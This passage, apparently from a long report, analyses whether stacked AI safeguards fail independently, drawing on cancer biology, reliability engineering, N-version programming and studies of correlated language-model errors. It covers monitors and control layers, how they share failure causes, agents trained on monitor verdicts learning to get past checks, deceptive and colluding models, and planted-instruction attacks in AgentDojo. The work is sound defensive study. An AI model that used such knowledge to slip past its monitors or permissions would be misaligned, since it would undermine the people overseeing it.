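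Of all the animals studied, bats fit least well with the idea that long life requires more barriers inside the cell. Simons cites research that found few such barriers in long-lived bats. Dujon and colleagues point instead to bats' robust immune systems, and Butler and colleagues mention one species, Rickett's big-footed bat, in which several genes linked to cancer have become less active. Bats have few cells, so Peto's problem applies to them only because of their long lives. The bowhead whale has many cells as well as a long life, but it seems to rely more on DNA repair than on extra barriers.

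### How the work may be divided

*A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* cites research that found only a threefold range in mutation burden, the number of mutations that a cell accumulates over a lifetime, across mammals whose body mass ranged 40,000-fold. People live about 40 times as long as mice, so if human cells end up with at most three times as many mutations as mouse cells, they must accumulate them at least 13 times more slowly. Caulin and colleagues used a difference of only 3.6-fold, so the larger figure makes prevention look more important.

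In Nunney's formula, C(ukT)^M, the mutation burden corresponds roughly to the part in brackets. If that part hardly changes from one mammal to another, a long life no longer adds much to the risk of cancer, and only the number of cells, C, calls for extra protection. In Caulin's bowel cancer model, each extra hit required for cancer reduces the risk 41-fold, so three would more than offset having 40,000 times as many cells. The calculation is crude, because mutation burden counts every mutation and very few of them are hits. But it would explain why both sides have good evidence, since slower mutation would provide most of the protection needed for a long life, and a few barriers could provide the protection needed for a large body.

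The claim that large animals evolved more barriers is therefore reasonable for some lineages but unproven as a general rule. Large rodents have a barrier that small ones lack, and human fibroblasts need more hits to become cancerous than mouse fibroblasts do. Nobody has shown that the number of independent barriers rises steadily from mouse to elephant to whale, and the bowhead is evidence against it. Engineers who want a precedent in nature for adding safeguards can cite the rodents, but the elephant's 20 copies of TP53 are a weak example, because most of those copies probably spread by accident and the ones that work may depend on a single original gene.

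## Do safety layers fail independently?

Three layers that each miss one harmful action in ten together miss only one in 1,000 if their failures are unrelated. A single cause that makes all of them fail together can matter more than everything else about them, even if it is rare. Reliability engineers often use a simple formula for this, called the beta-factor model. Suppose that each of M layers fails with probability q, and that a share b of each layer's failures comes from a common cause that hits every layer. The chance that they all fail at once is about:

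bq + ((1 − b)q)^M

The first term is the probability that a common cause makes every layer fail, and the second is the probability that all M layers fail separately. With q = 0.1, b = 0.1 and three layers, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.0007, or about 0.011 in total. A common cause behind one failure in ten makes the three layers about 11 times as likely to fail together as they would be if they were independent.

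Adding layers hardly helps, because M appears only in the second term. The table shows how many of 100,000 harmful actions would get through if each layer missed one in ten.

| Layers | No common cause | 1% of failures have a common cause | 10% of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,080 | 1,810 |
| 3 | 100 | 197 | 1,073 |
| 5 | 1 | 101 | 1,001 |
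| 10 | 0.00001 | 100 | 1,000 |

The ten-layer figure of one in ten billion is especially sensitive to shared causes of failure. If one in a million of each layer's failures came from a cause that disabled all ten, the chance of all ten failing would be one in ten million, 1,000 times higher.

Adding a layer that the common cause doesn't affect helps far more than adding another of the same kind. In the last column, a fourth layer like the first three would reduce the 1,073 actions to 1,007, while one that also missed one in ten, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce them to 107.

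The model is crude. Many common causes disable only some layers, and b is hard to measure in advance. But the model shows that the case for stacking barriers depends heavily on b, which the simple multiplication leaves out.

### Common causes in cells

The protein p53 is a common point of failure for several of a cell's defences, because it helps to trigger the pause for repairs, the permanent stop and cell death. If these were three independent barriers that took two hits each, a cell would need six hits to lose them all. Because they share p53, two hits to TP53, the gene for p53, can badly weaken all three. A papillomavirus can do the same.

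Other barriers to cancer remain after a cell loses p53. In experiments by Firsanov and colleagues, human fibroblasts needed four more changes before they behaved like cancer cells, and in a living body the immune system is another barrier. The formula therefore overstates the risk from losing p53, because it assumes that a common cause disables every barrier.

DNA repair creates a different kind of dependence. A cell that loses a repair gene can still stop dividing or kill itself, but it acquires each later hit faster. If its mutation rate rises tenfold and it needs four more hits, it becomes about 10,000 times as likely to start a cancer. The beta-factor model leaves out this effect because it holds q fixed.

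The plumbing firm could run into both problems. If the clerk who manages the supplier list can also raise the limit on the agent's bank account, a thief with the clerk's password can disable two layers at once. If the owner stops the morning checks of the safeguards, nothing fails that day, but later faults in any of them will last longer.

### Copies and alternatives

*Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2010) distinguishes two kinds of backup in biological systems. Redundancy means having several copies of the same component. Degeneracy means having different components that can do the same job in some conditions but do different jobs in others. For example, cells can break down glucose through two separate pathways, and either can substitute for the other even though their overall effects differ.

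The redundancy of 20 working copies of TP53 would protect a cell well against mutations that damage one copy at a time, but the copies wouldn't be 20 independent barriers because they would all make the same protein, p53. A virus that destroys p53 would destroy it whichever copy it came from, and a fault in the signals that activate p53 could affect all of it. Some of the elephant's copies are also broken.

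Overlapping functions can also let spare capacity in one place relieve a shortage several steps away. Whitacre imagines workers who can each do two tasks. If one task needs more people, a worker can switch to it from a second task, and someone from a third can fill the gap. Identical workers could only replace one another. In Whitacre's simulations, systems of partly overlapping proteins withstood mutations better than direct substitution alone would explain. But this is an opinion paper that relies partly on abstract models, and Whitacre acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the robustness of living things comes from degeneracy.

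Engineers tend to avoid such overlap. They usually give each component one job, which makes cause and effect easier to trace. For reliability, they add copies. The plumbing firm's separate bank account is closer to degeneracy, because the firm normally uses it just to pay bills, but it also limits the loss from a fraud.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers once hoped to make backups independent by having separate teams each write a program to the same specification, a method called N-version programming. The system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a related method for its flaps and slats, with two programs that disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much.

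Knight and Leveson published the classic test of this idea, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a shared set might have filtered out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

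The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 such inputs if the programs had failed independently. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, while their individual failure rates imply fewer than one under independence. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

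About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and every shared fault Knight and Leveson had analysed affected programs from both universities. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in pure mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that this leads people working separately to make mistakes in the same places.

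Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to propose N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had tested casual classroom programming, without the strict development rules that the method requires. They also pointed to a UCLA study that found only one identical pair among 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson noted that their programs had failed much less often than those in the UCLA experiments with reported failure rates, although one of those experiments may have used unusually difficult inputs. The study with 82 faults had counted identical faults without testing whether failures coincided. Counting identical faults can miss coincident failures, since some of the students' programs failed on the same inputs through faults that looked unrelated.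 A NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, later analysed 20 other programs and also rejected independence. This section takes the critics' arguments from their opponents' quotations, but the NASA result is a good reason to think that the original finding was not just a product of sloppy student work.

N-version programming still reduced failures, and Knight and Leveson complained that critics had read the finding as showing it was useless. A single program failed about 700 times in a million on average, while a majority vote of three failed about 40 times, or roughly 18 times less often. If the failures had been independent, a vote of three would have failed only about once in a million.

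A vote also fails more easily than a stack of safeguards, because two wrong programs out of three are enough to lose the vote, while a harmful action gets through three safeguards only if all three miss it.

All 27 programs were ordinary code, so they would count as non-learned, but they still failed together because they all had to solve the same difficult problem. Keeping training out of a safeguard therefore doesn't make it independent of other safeguards. The payment program and the bank account at the plumbing firm have different jobs, which is a better reason to expect their failures to be unrelated.

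Testing can reveal dependence between safety layers, but two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) likewise advise engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of components in a multi-agent system without evidence that the components fail independently.

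### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used 23 models in five agent systems and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many made the same mistake when checking whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agent systems.

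Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three programs. The average program failed on 387 inputs and the average group on 131. They consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. However, most of the gain came from outvoting one bad program that failed on 10,469 inputs. Without it, the average program would have failed on 173.

The worst group failed on 419 inputs. Voting removed errors that only one program made, but not mistakes that two members of a group shared. This is much like the floor in the beta-factor model, which adding similar layers can't lower.

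### Seven alignment techniques

Dung and Mai ask whether the methods that developers use to align AI models have similar weaknesses. They consider seven:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the human ratings with ratings from an AI that follows written principles.
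- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will end up better than its supervisor.
- In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner.
- In representation engineering, developers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
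- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but pursues no goals of its own.
- In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AIs, and developers train a stronger AI on the result.

They compare these with seven conditions that could make a technique fail. One is that developers may not use a technique that is expensive or makes their models less capable. Others are a very large or sudden gain in AI capabilities, models that learn early in training to fake good behaviour, and AIs that collude. A fifth is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The last two are tasks that are as hard to check as to do, and models that behave well in training but generalise badly to new situations.

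The table gives Dung and Mai's judgement of whether each condition could defeat each technique.

| Technique | Cost | Capability gains | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
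| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training methods, but they share five weaknesses. A developer who used all three would still be exposed to all five. Debate and representation engineering make a much better pair, because bad generalisation is the only condition in the table that clearly defeats both. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them, although it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

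These are theoretical judgements, and Dung and Mai call them highly exploratory. Their text also contradicts the table in places. It describes capability gains as a definite weakness of Scientist AI, where the table has "unclear". It says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as free of both. For representation engineering, the table and the detailed discussion both list bad generalisation as a weakness, but a later passage gives early deception as the only one. If that passage were right, debate and representation engineering would have no clear weakness in common.

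Even a perfect version of the table wouldn't give a value for b, because two techniques that can both fail when models are deceptive may still fail on different models or at different times. The table shows where to look for common causes, but measuring their effect takes experiments.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model make very similar mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), researchers asked small models for rough estimates of quantities. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91 (0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched), compared with 0.59 for two different models. At a correlation of 0.59, averaging 30 answers from different models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.65 independent answers. By the same formula, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to only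 1.1 independent answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set, compared with 33% for random choice. On the other set, which covered 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The most capable candidates for an AI monitor may therefore also be the most likely to miss another capable model's errors.

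The best measure for safety layers is how often all the models fail at once. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models as judges on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. If each judge was wrong about a third of the time, as the paper's results suggest, b in the beta-factor model would be roughly 0.15.

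*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found a similar floor with 15 leading models. On about 3% of questions, every model was wrong. The study also found that the average correlation between pairs of models greatly underestimates how often they all fail together. A developer who tested safeguards only two at a time could therefore be too optimistic about the whole stack.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much results depend on how a system combines its models. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote would usually override a single correct model, while layers that can each block an action alone could in principle benefit from it.

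*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, among the strongest AI judges, using models from different companies made little difference to how correlated their errors were. The average correlation was 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Strong and weaker models shared fewer errors with each other than within their own groups, but mixing them didn't always make a majority vote more accurate.

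Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to identify independent models in advance. They borrowed the idea from ecology that an ecosystem is more resilient if species that do the same job respond differently to a shock. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models. To detect patterns shared by two models, they measured how well a compression program could shorten the two models' answers together. They then compared the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks, after adjusting for wrong answers that most models tend to give.

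Pairs of models with the least similar patterns had about half as much excess shared failure as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers had almost no effect. But even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance would predict, and Tieman and Markou haven't yet tested whether choosing such models makes a system safer.

A different type of learned component may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The results don't show how much of this overlap came from similar training and how much from unclear grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

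The size of these correlations is uncertain. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the average correlation between models from six companies was 0.43 with one grading method and 0.21 with another, on only 41 questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports one nearly independent pair, Claude and Gemini, with a correlation of 0.12 across 62 tasks, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another. Developers can't assume that two models are independent just because different companies made them, but they may be able to find nearly independent pairs for a particular task.

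People's errors may be less alike than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This suggests a second human reviewer may be more useful than a second AI model, though the comparison doesn't measure how often a person and a model make the same mistake.

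The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that the safety layers around Anthropic's models fail independently. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

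The measurements also come mostly from answering questions and grading answers, and they compare learned components only with one another, so they don't measure how often a language model and a spending cap would both let through the same harmful payment. The payment program at the plumbing firm never reads the emails, so the people who run the safeguards are a more likely common cause of failure. An owner who mistakes a fraudster for a real supplier might add the fraudster's account to the payment program's list and tell the classifier to trust the fraudster's emails.

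## What an added layer costs, and whether it weakens the others

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank argues that in living things a new protection tends to make the older ones worse. The arithmetic for stacked layers leaves out this possibility and the direct drawbacks of a new layer. A safeguard sometimes stops harmless actions and can even cause an accident.

### The paradox of robustness

Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, uses cancer to explain the idea. Suppose a species has a brake on cell division and then evolves a second protection, which kills cells whose brake has failed. At first the animals get less cancer. But an animal born with a weak brake is now harmed much less by it, so natural selection removes weak brakes less efficiently. Mutations that damage the brake spread, and selection may even favour a worse brake if it uses fewer of the body's resources. Eventually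 the species can't do without the second protection, because the brake is no longer good enough to work alone.

Frank's paradox of robustness is that protecting a system from failures of its parts lets the parts decay. The cycle can repeat, and each round adds a layer that evolution can't easily remove.

In an extreme case, adding a layer leaves the species no safer than it was. In *Evolutionary layering and the limits to cellular perfection* (2012), Michael Lynch (not the Lynch who commented on Butler's data) argues that genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene variant is, limits how far selection can refine a cell. Suppose drift stops selection from improving a protection once it fails only one time in a million. With two protections, selection acts on how often both fail. Each could decay until it failed one time in 1,000, and the pair would again fail one time in a million.

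### A model with two traits

Frank (2007), in *Maladaptation and the Paradox of Robustness in Evolution*, modelled one trait that does a job and another that buffers it against disturbances. The example is a receptor, a protein that should send a signal when the right molecule binds to it. Wrong molecules bind too, but they fall off sooner. The receptor therefore waits a moment before it signals, which gives most of the wrong ones time to leave. The animal's fitness is:

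w = e^(−cδ) × e^(−τ) × (1 − b × e^(−(1+δ)τ))

- δ is the working trait: how much faster wrong molecules fall off than right ones
- τ is the buffer: how long the receptor waits
- c is the cost of a more discriminating receptor
- b is how common and how harmful the wrong molecules are

The first factor is the penalty for telling right molecules from wrong ones, the second is the chance that a right molecule stays long enough to cause a signal, and the third is the loss from false signals.

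With c at 0.1 and b at 1, fitness is highest when δ is about 3.0 and τ about 0.40. If b rises to 100 and the waiting time can't change, the best δ is 14.5. If both traits can evolve, τ roughly doubles to 0.83 and δ reaches only 7.3. With the better buffer, the receptor ends up half as discriminating as it would with a fixed waiting time, but fitness is 50% higher.

So "decay" in this model means that the trait falls short of what selection would have produced without the extra buffering. The trait may still improve in absolute terms, as it does here. Frank compares this to glasses, which might let natural eyesight worsen over many generations even though people see better wearing them.

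In the model, the shortfall has two causes. A good buffer makes it worthwhile to use designs that need fewer resources, and it also lets harmful mutations build up. Frank expects the first to matter more, because mutation is usually a weak force. That makes the idea more relevant to engineers, because they work within budgets but don't have to deal with mutations.

### Cheap disks and a shortage of animals

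Frank's best example comes from computer storage. Hard drives were once expensive, partly because a failed drive could destroy the only copy of someone's data. Engineers then developed RAID ("redundant arrays of inexpensive disks"), which spreads data over several disks with enough duplication to rebuild whatever a failed disk held. A technician can replace that disk while the system keeps running. Because one failure now does little harm, designers choose cheap disks with relatively high failure rates.

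Frank admits that compelling examples in biology are hard to find, because a biologist would have to show when a new protection arose and then trace how the older parts declined. In *Evolution of Robustness and Cellular Stochasticity of Gene Expression* (Frank, 2013), he writes that the force "may be weak and of little consequence" and proposes a test with bacteria that secrete digestive enzymes. In a well-mixed liquid, each cell feeds on what the whole population's enzymes have digested, so one cell's poor performance hardly matters. If Frank is right, cells that evolve in the liquid should become more variable, and perhaps worse at making the enzymes, than cells that depend on their own.

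An added layer plausibly weakens the others in some cases. Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021), in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, report a talk in which Frank discussed warm-blooded animals. Their steady body temperature means that their proteins needn't work across a wide temperature range, so selection should favour proteins that work in a narrower range and need fewer resources. *Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model* also reports the effect in a computer simulation, where selection put less pressure on the genes that set an embryo's layout when cells could correct errors in that layout.

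The bowhead whale could be another case. Its good DNA repair may have allowed an older barrier to decay, which would explain why its fibroblasts need fewer hits than human ones to become cancerous. But the whale's ancestors may never have had that barrier, and nobody has worked out the order of events.

### Would AI developers let their layers decay?

AI developers choose their safeguards deliberately, so they can stop this process in ways evolution can't. They can set a minimum standard for each layer and test each one with the others switched off. The plumbing firm could send its classifier 100 fake invoices a month on a test system that has no payment program. If the classifier used to miss about ten and now misses 25, the owner will know it has weakened, even if no fraud has succeeded. Engineers can also scrap a bad design and start again, as Frank points out.

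But deliberate design doesn't prevent decay. Engineers deliberately chose the cheap disks, which was sensible because they knew how often the disks failed and designed the array to tolerate those failures. The danger is that people will cut back on a safeguard without measuring how much protection they have lost.

Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes how this happens in industry. In a system with several defences, breaking one has no immediate, visible effect. People under pressure to save money or effort therefore tend to cut corners, and the defences "degenerate systematically through time". Each person's safety margin also depends on whether others have kept up their defences, which that person usually can't see. Rasmussen attributes the disasters at Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge to this drift, not to independent errors that happened to coincide.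 At Zeebrugge, where a ferry capsized, people in different parts of the shipping company had each tried to save time or money.

This is close to relaxed selection in animals, where a weak brake on cancer no longer causes deaths, so selection stops removing it. Managers similarly stop paying for a defence when neglecting it no longer causes accidents. Once the plumbing firm's payment program blocks every fraud, for example, the owner may see no reason to keep updating the classifier.

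A new layer can fail to make a system safer if it slightly weakens many old ones. Suppose a developer has two independent layers, each of which misses 10% of harmful actions, and adds a third that is equally good. The system would be no safer than before if the old layers each began to miss 32%. If the developer had five layers and added a sixth, the benefit would disappear once the old layers each missed about 16%.

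Layers that take little effort or money to maintain are less likely to decay. In the discussion after Frank's talk, someone observed that solutions in simulated evolution tend to persist once a program has found them. Frank suggested that living things face more pervasive demands on their resources, such as having to make each protein. A spending cap takes almost nothing to leave in place, whereas human review is expensive every day, so a developer under pressure to release a product would probably cut the review first.

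Training could reproduce Frank's process more directly. Suppose a developer trains the plumbing firm's agent with the payment program running and rewards it only for the final state of the accounts. If the program blocks a fraudulent payment, the accounts are unharmed and the agent's reward doesn't fall, so training does little to make the agent more careful. Penalising each blocked attempt would restore the pressure to be careful, but it could also teach the agent to get past the check, the danger Shah and colleagues see in training a model on its monitor's verdicts. It would be safer to train the agent in a simulation without the payment program, where a bad payment goes through and lowers the agent's reward.

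Rasmussen's cases come from shipping, chemical plants and nuclear power. An equivalent case in AI would be a developer weakening one safeguard because it had added another. The July incidents at Anthropic don't quite fit, because they involved relying on a single layer rather than letting old layers decay after adding a new one.

Rasmussen doubts that wider safety margins or safety campaigns are enough, because people adapt to a wider margin by using it up, and a campaign works only while it continues. He prefers to make the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them. For AI safeguards, that would mean reporting the miss rates of each layer and of the whole system within the company.

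### Mice with too much protection

Protection can also be harmful in itself. *Cancer Cachexia and Dysregulated Phosphate Metabolism* summarises a 2002 study by Tyner and colleagues of mice with an altered copy of the p53 gene that kept their normal p53 overactive. More than 45% of ordinary mice developed tumours, while the altered mice were highly resistant. But the altered mice lived 96 weeks on average, compared with 118 for ordinary mice. The altered mice's bones thinned, their skin and spleens wasted, and their thigh muscles weighed less than half as much as normal. According to *Increased Arf/p53 activity in stem cells, aging and cancer*, a second line of mice with a different shortened p53 also had fewer tumours and aged early.

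*Balancing DNA repair to prevent ageing and cancer* explains that killing too many damaged cells can use up the stem cells that renew a tissue, and that stopping too many from dividing can fill the tissue with these inactive cells. The bowhead whale seems to avoid some of this harm by repairing cells that a stricter defence would kill.

However, stronger protection doesn't always shorten life. "Super-p53" mice have an extra p53 gene with its normal control region, so the gene responds only when needed. They got less cancer than usual and lived as long. Mice that also had an extra copy of Arf, another tumour suppressor, lived longer than usual. *Metabolic Regulation by p53 Family Members* therefore attributes the early ageing to abnormal, constant p53 activity.

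*The Changes in the p53 Protein across the Animal Kingdom* describes the evidence as conflicting. It reports early aging in people with an inherited fault in MDM2, the protein that keeps p53 levels low. But in these people, too, the body can't turn p53 down properly, so their condition fits the same explanation.

Tollis and colleagues compare the super-p53 mice to elephants because both have extra copies of the gene. The comparison is loose, since the mice received a complete, normally controlled gene, while the elephant's retrogenes are broken. The mice still suggest that how much harm a barrier does depends heavily on how often it acts when nothing is wrong.

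### How false alarms add up

Frank's receptor has this problem too. When its waiting time doubles, the share of right molecules that produce a signal falls from 67% to 44%. AI safeguards likewise block some legitimate actions, and each layer adds its own mistakes. If five independent layers each wrongly block 2% of legitimate actions, together they block about 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵).

The effect is much larger for an agent that takes many actions in a row. With one such layer, a task of 20 legitimate actions has a 67% chance of finishing without a false alarm. With five, the chance is only 13%.

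Layers block more legitimate actions in total when their mistakes are independent. If all five made their mistakes on the same actions, they would block only 2% of legitimate actions. Developers want layers that miss different harmful actions, but layers that judge actions differently will probably also block different legitimate ones.

Each later layer also stops fewer harmful actions than the one before it, while wrongly blocking nearly as many legitimate ones. In the earlier example, an agent performs a billion actions a year, of which 10,000 are harmful. The table shows what each layer adds if the layers check actions in turn, each missing one harmful action in ten and wrongly blocking 2% of legitimate ones.

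| Layer | Harmful actions stopped per year | Legitimate actions blocked per year | False alarms per harmful action stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,000 | 20.0 million | 2,200 |
| Second | 900 | 19.6 million | 22,000 |
| Third | 90 | 19.2 million | 210,000 |
| Fourth | 9 | 18.8 million | 2.1 million |
| Fifth | 0.9 | 18.4 million | 20 million |

The fifth layer might still be worth having if a single harmful action could kill people, but it clearly wouldn't be worth having to stop a fraudulent £900 invoice.

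A developer could instead block an action only when at least two of the five layers flag it. False alarms would fall from 9.6% to about 0.4%, but harmful actions getting through would rise from one every ten years to between four and five a year. The developer could also send doubtful actions to a person, but 96 million a year would be far too many to review.

False alarms can also lead people to weaken the safeguards. Norman (2004) observes in *With safety and security, more can be less* that the most dedicated workers will defeat a security measure that stops them from doing their jobs, for instance by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. People may also stop believing the alarms and dismiss correct ones, as Anthropic's reviewers sometimes did.

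### When the safeguard causes the accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and affect one another quickly, and that backups make such systems more complicated and encourage people to take risks. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) retells one of his examples. Engineers had added a piece of zirconium to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

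John Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With one engine, the chance of disaster is 10%. A second engine cuts it to 2.8%, but a third raises it to 3.0% and a fourth to 3.9%, because each extra engine could also explode. Boeing used similar reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than it would be with four.

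An AI safeguard can add risk in the same way if it has powers of its own. Suppose the plumbing firm buys a monitoring service that needs the password to its main bank account. The service may catch some frauds, but a thief who breaks into it can take far more than the £3,000 the agent could lose.

Downer also notes that backups need a system to manage them, and that engineers can't keep adding backups for that system. A program that combines the outputs of five AI safeguards to decide whether to block an action could therefore be a single point of failure for all five.

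Adding people as safeguards creates further problems. After the September 11 attacks, the US government came under pressure to post more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. Norman summarises Sagan's three reasons as common-cause failure; shirking, in which people check less carefully when they know that others are checking; and overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. Norman suspects that shirking helps explain why more than 100 reviewers missed upside-down switches in NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004.

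Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards affect one another's performance, unlike separate technical parts. He thinks the problem extends to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety task. A simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three reasons. In the simulation, common-cause failures could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made the effect worse. Sagan's argument counts most strongly against adding more human reviewers, because people can shirk. Shirking is less of a concern with a spending cap, where it can only come from the person who sets the cap.

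Dulac and colleagues accept much of Perrow's criticism of redundancy but reject his conclusion that some systems can't be made safe. They think he overlooked other ways to improve safety, many of which make a system simpler. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or separate parts so that trouble in one doesn't spread. Air traffic control is safe largely because it divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, which gives controllers time to correct mistakes. Some measures, such as lifeboats, work even if nobody predicted the cause of the accident.

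This reply favours prevention over adding layers, since Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. But it also supports some of the simplest non-learned safeguards. The plumbing firm's separate bank account limits the loss whatever goes wrong with the agent, and the limit doesn't depend on recognising fake invoices. For more protection, the firm could keep £1,500 in the account instead of £3,000. That would halve the most a fraudster could take without adding another part that could fail, although the firm would have to top up the account more often.

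## What non-learned safeguards can guarantee around a learned component

The plumbing firm's owner could only estimate how much a second trained classifier would improve the firm's defences, because trained models often make the same mistakes. A fixed rule can guarantee something about every case, including cases nobody has thought of. The payment program, for example, blocks any payment to an account that isn't on its list, however persuasive the email requesting it. Such guarantees are usually narrow, and each depends on an assumption that someone has to keep true.

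An engineer can put a safeguard on a computer that the agent cannot change, so no flaw in the model's weights can alter the rule. Cells have nothing quite like this. A tumour suppressor gene sits in the same genome as the genes whose faults it guards against, so copying errors and radiation can damage both. The immune system works from outside the cell, but its cells inherit the same genome.

People can undo that separation without noticing. If the firm later asks the agent to maintain all its software, the agent will be able to edit the payment program, and the safeguard will be as exposed as a tumour suppressor gene. Pan and colleagues recommend describing an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted service account (a login for a program rather than a person). The restrictions should be permissions and checks that the agent can't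 waive.

### Permissions and isolation

The simplest way to guarantee that an agent can't do something is to withhold the access it would need. The firm's agent can't pay anyone from the main bank account because it doesn't have the password. Nobody has to predict why the agent might try, or recognise the attempt, so the safeguard works equally well against a mistake, a fraudster's instructions and a model with bad aims.

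Software outside the model enforces permissions by checking each of the agent's requests against a list of permitted actions and refusing any that aren't on it. A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it also blocks actions that nobody thought to forbid.

A good test of such a system assumes that the model has already gone wrong. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material they read. In 609 combinations of task and attack, it inserts the harmful request directly, as though the model had chosen it, rather than trying to trick the model. The result therefore depends mainly on the permissions and hardly at all on how easily a particular model is tricked. In interactive use, the protection reduced the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage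 points.

All of this assumes that the system is isolated as specified, which it wasn't in the July incidents at Anthropic. Permissions are also coarse. An agent that answers customers needs permission to send email, which also lets it send the customer list to a stranger.

### Rules on where untrusted data may go

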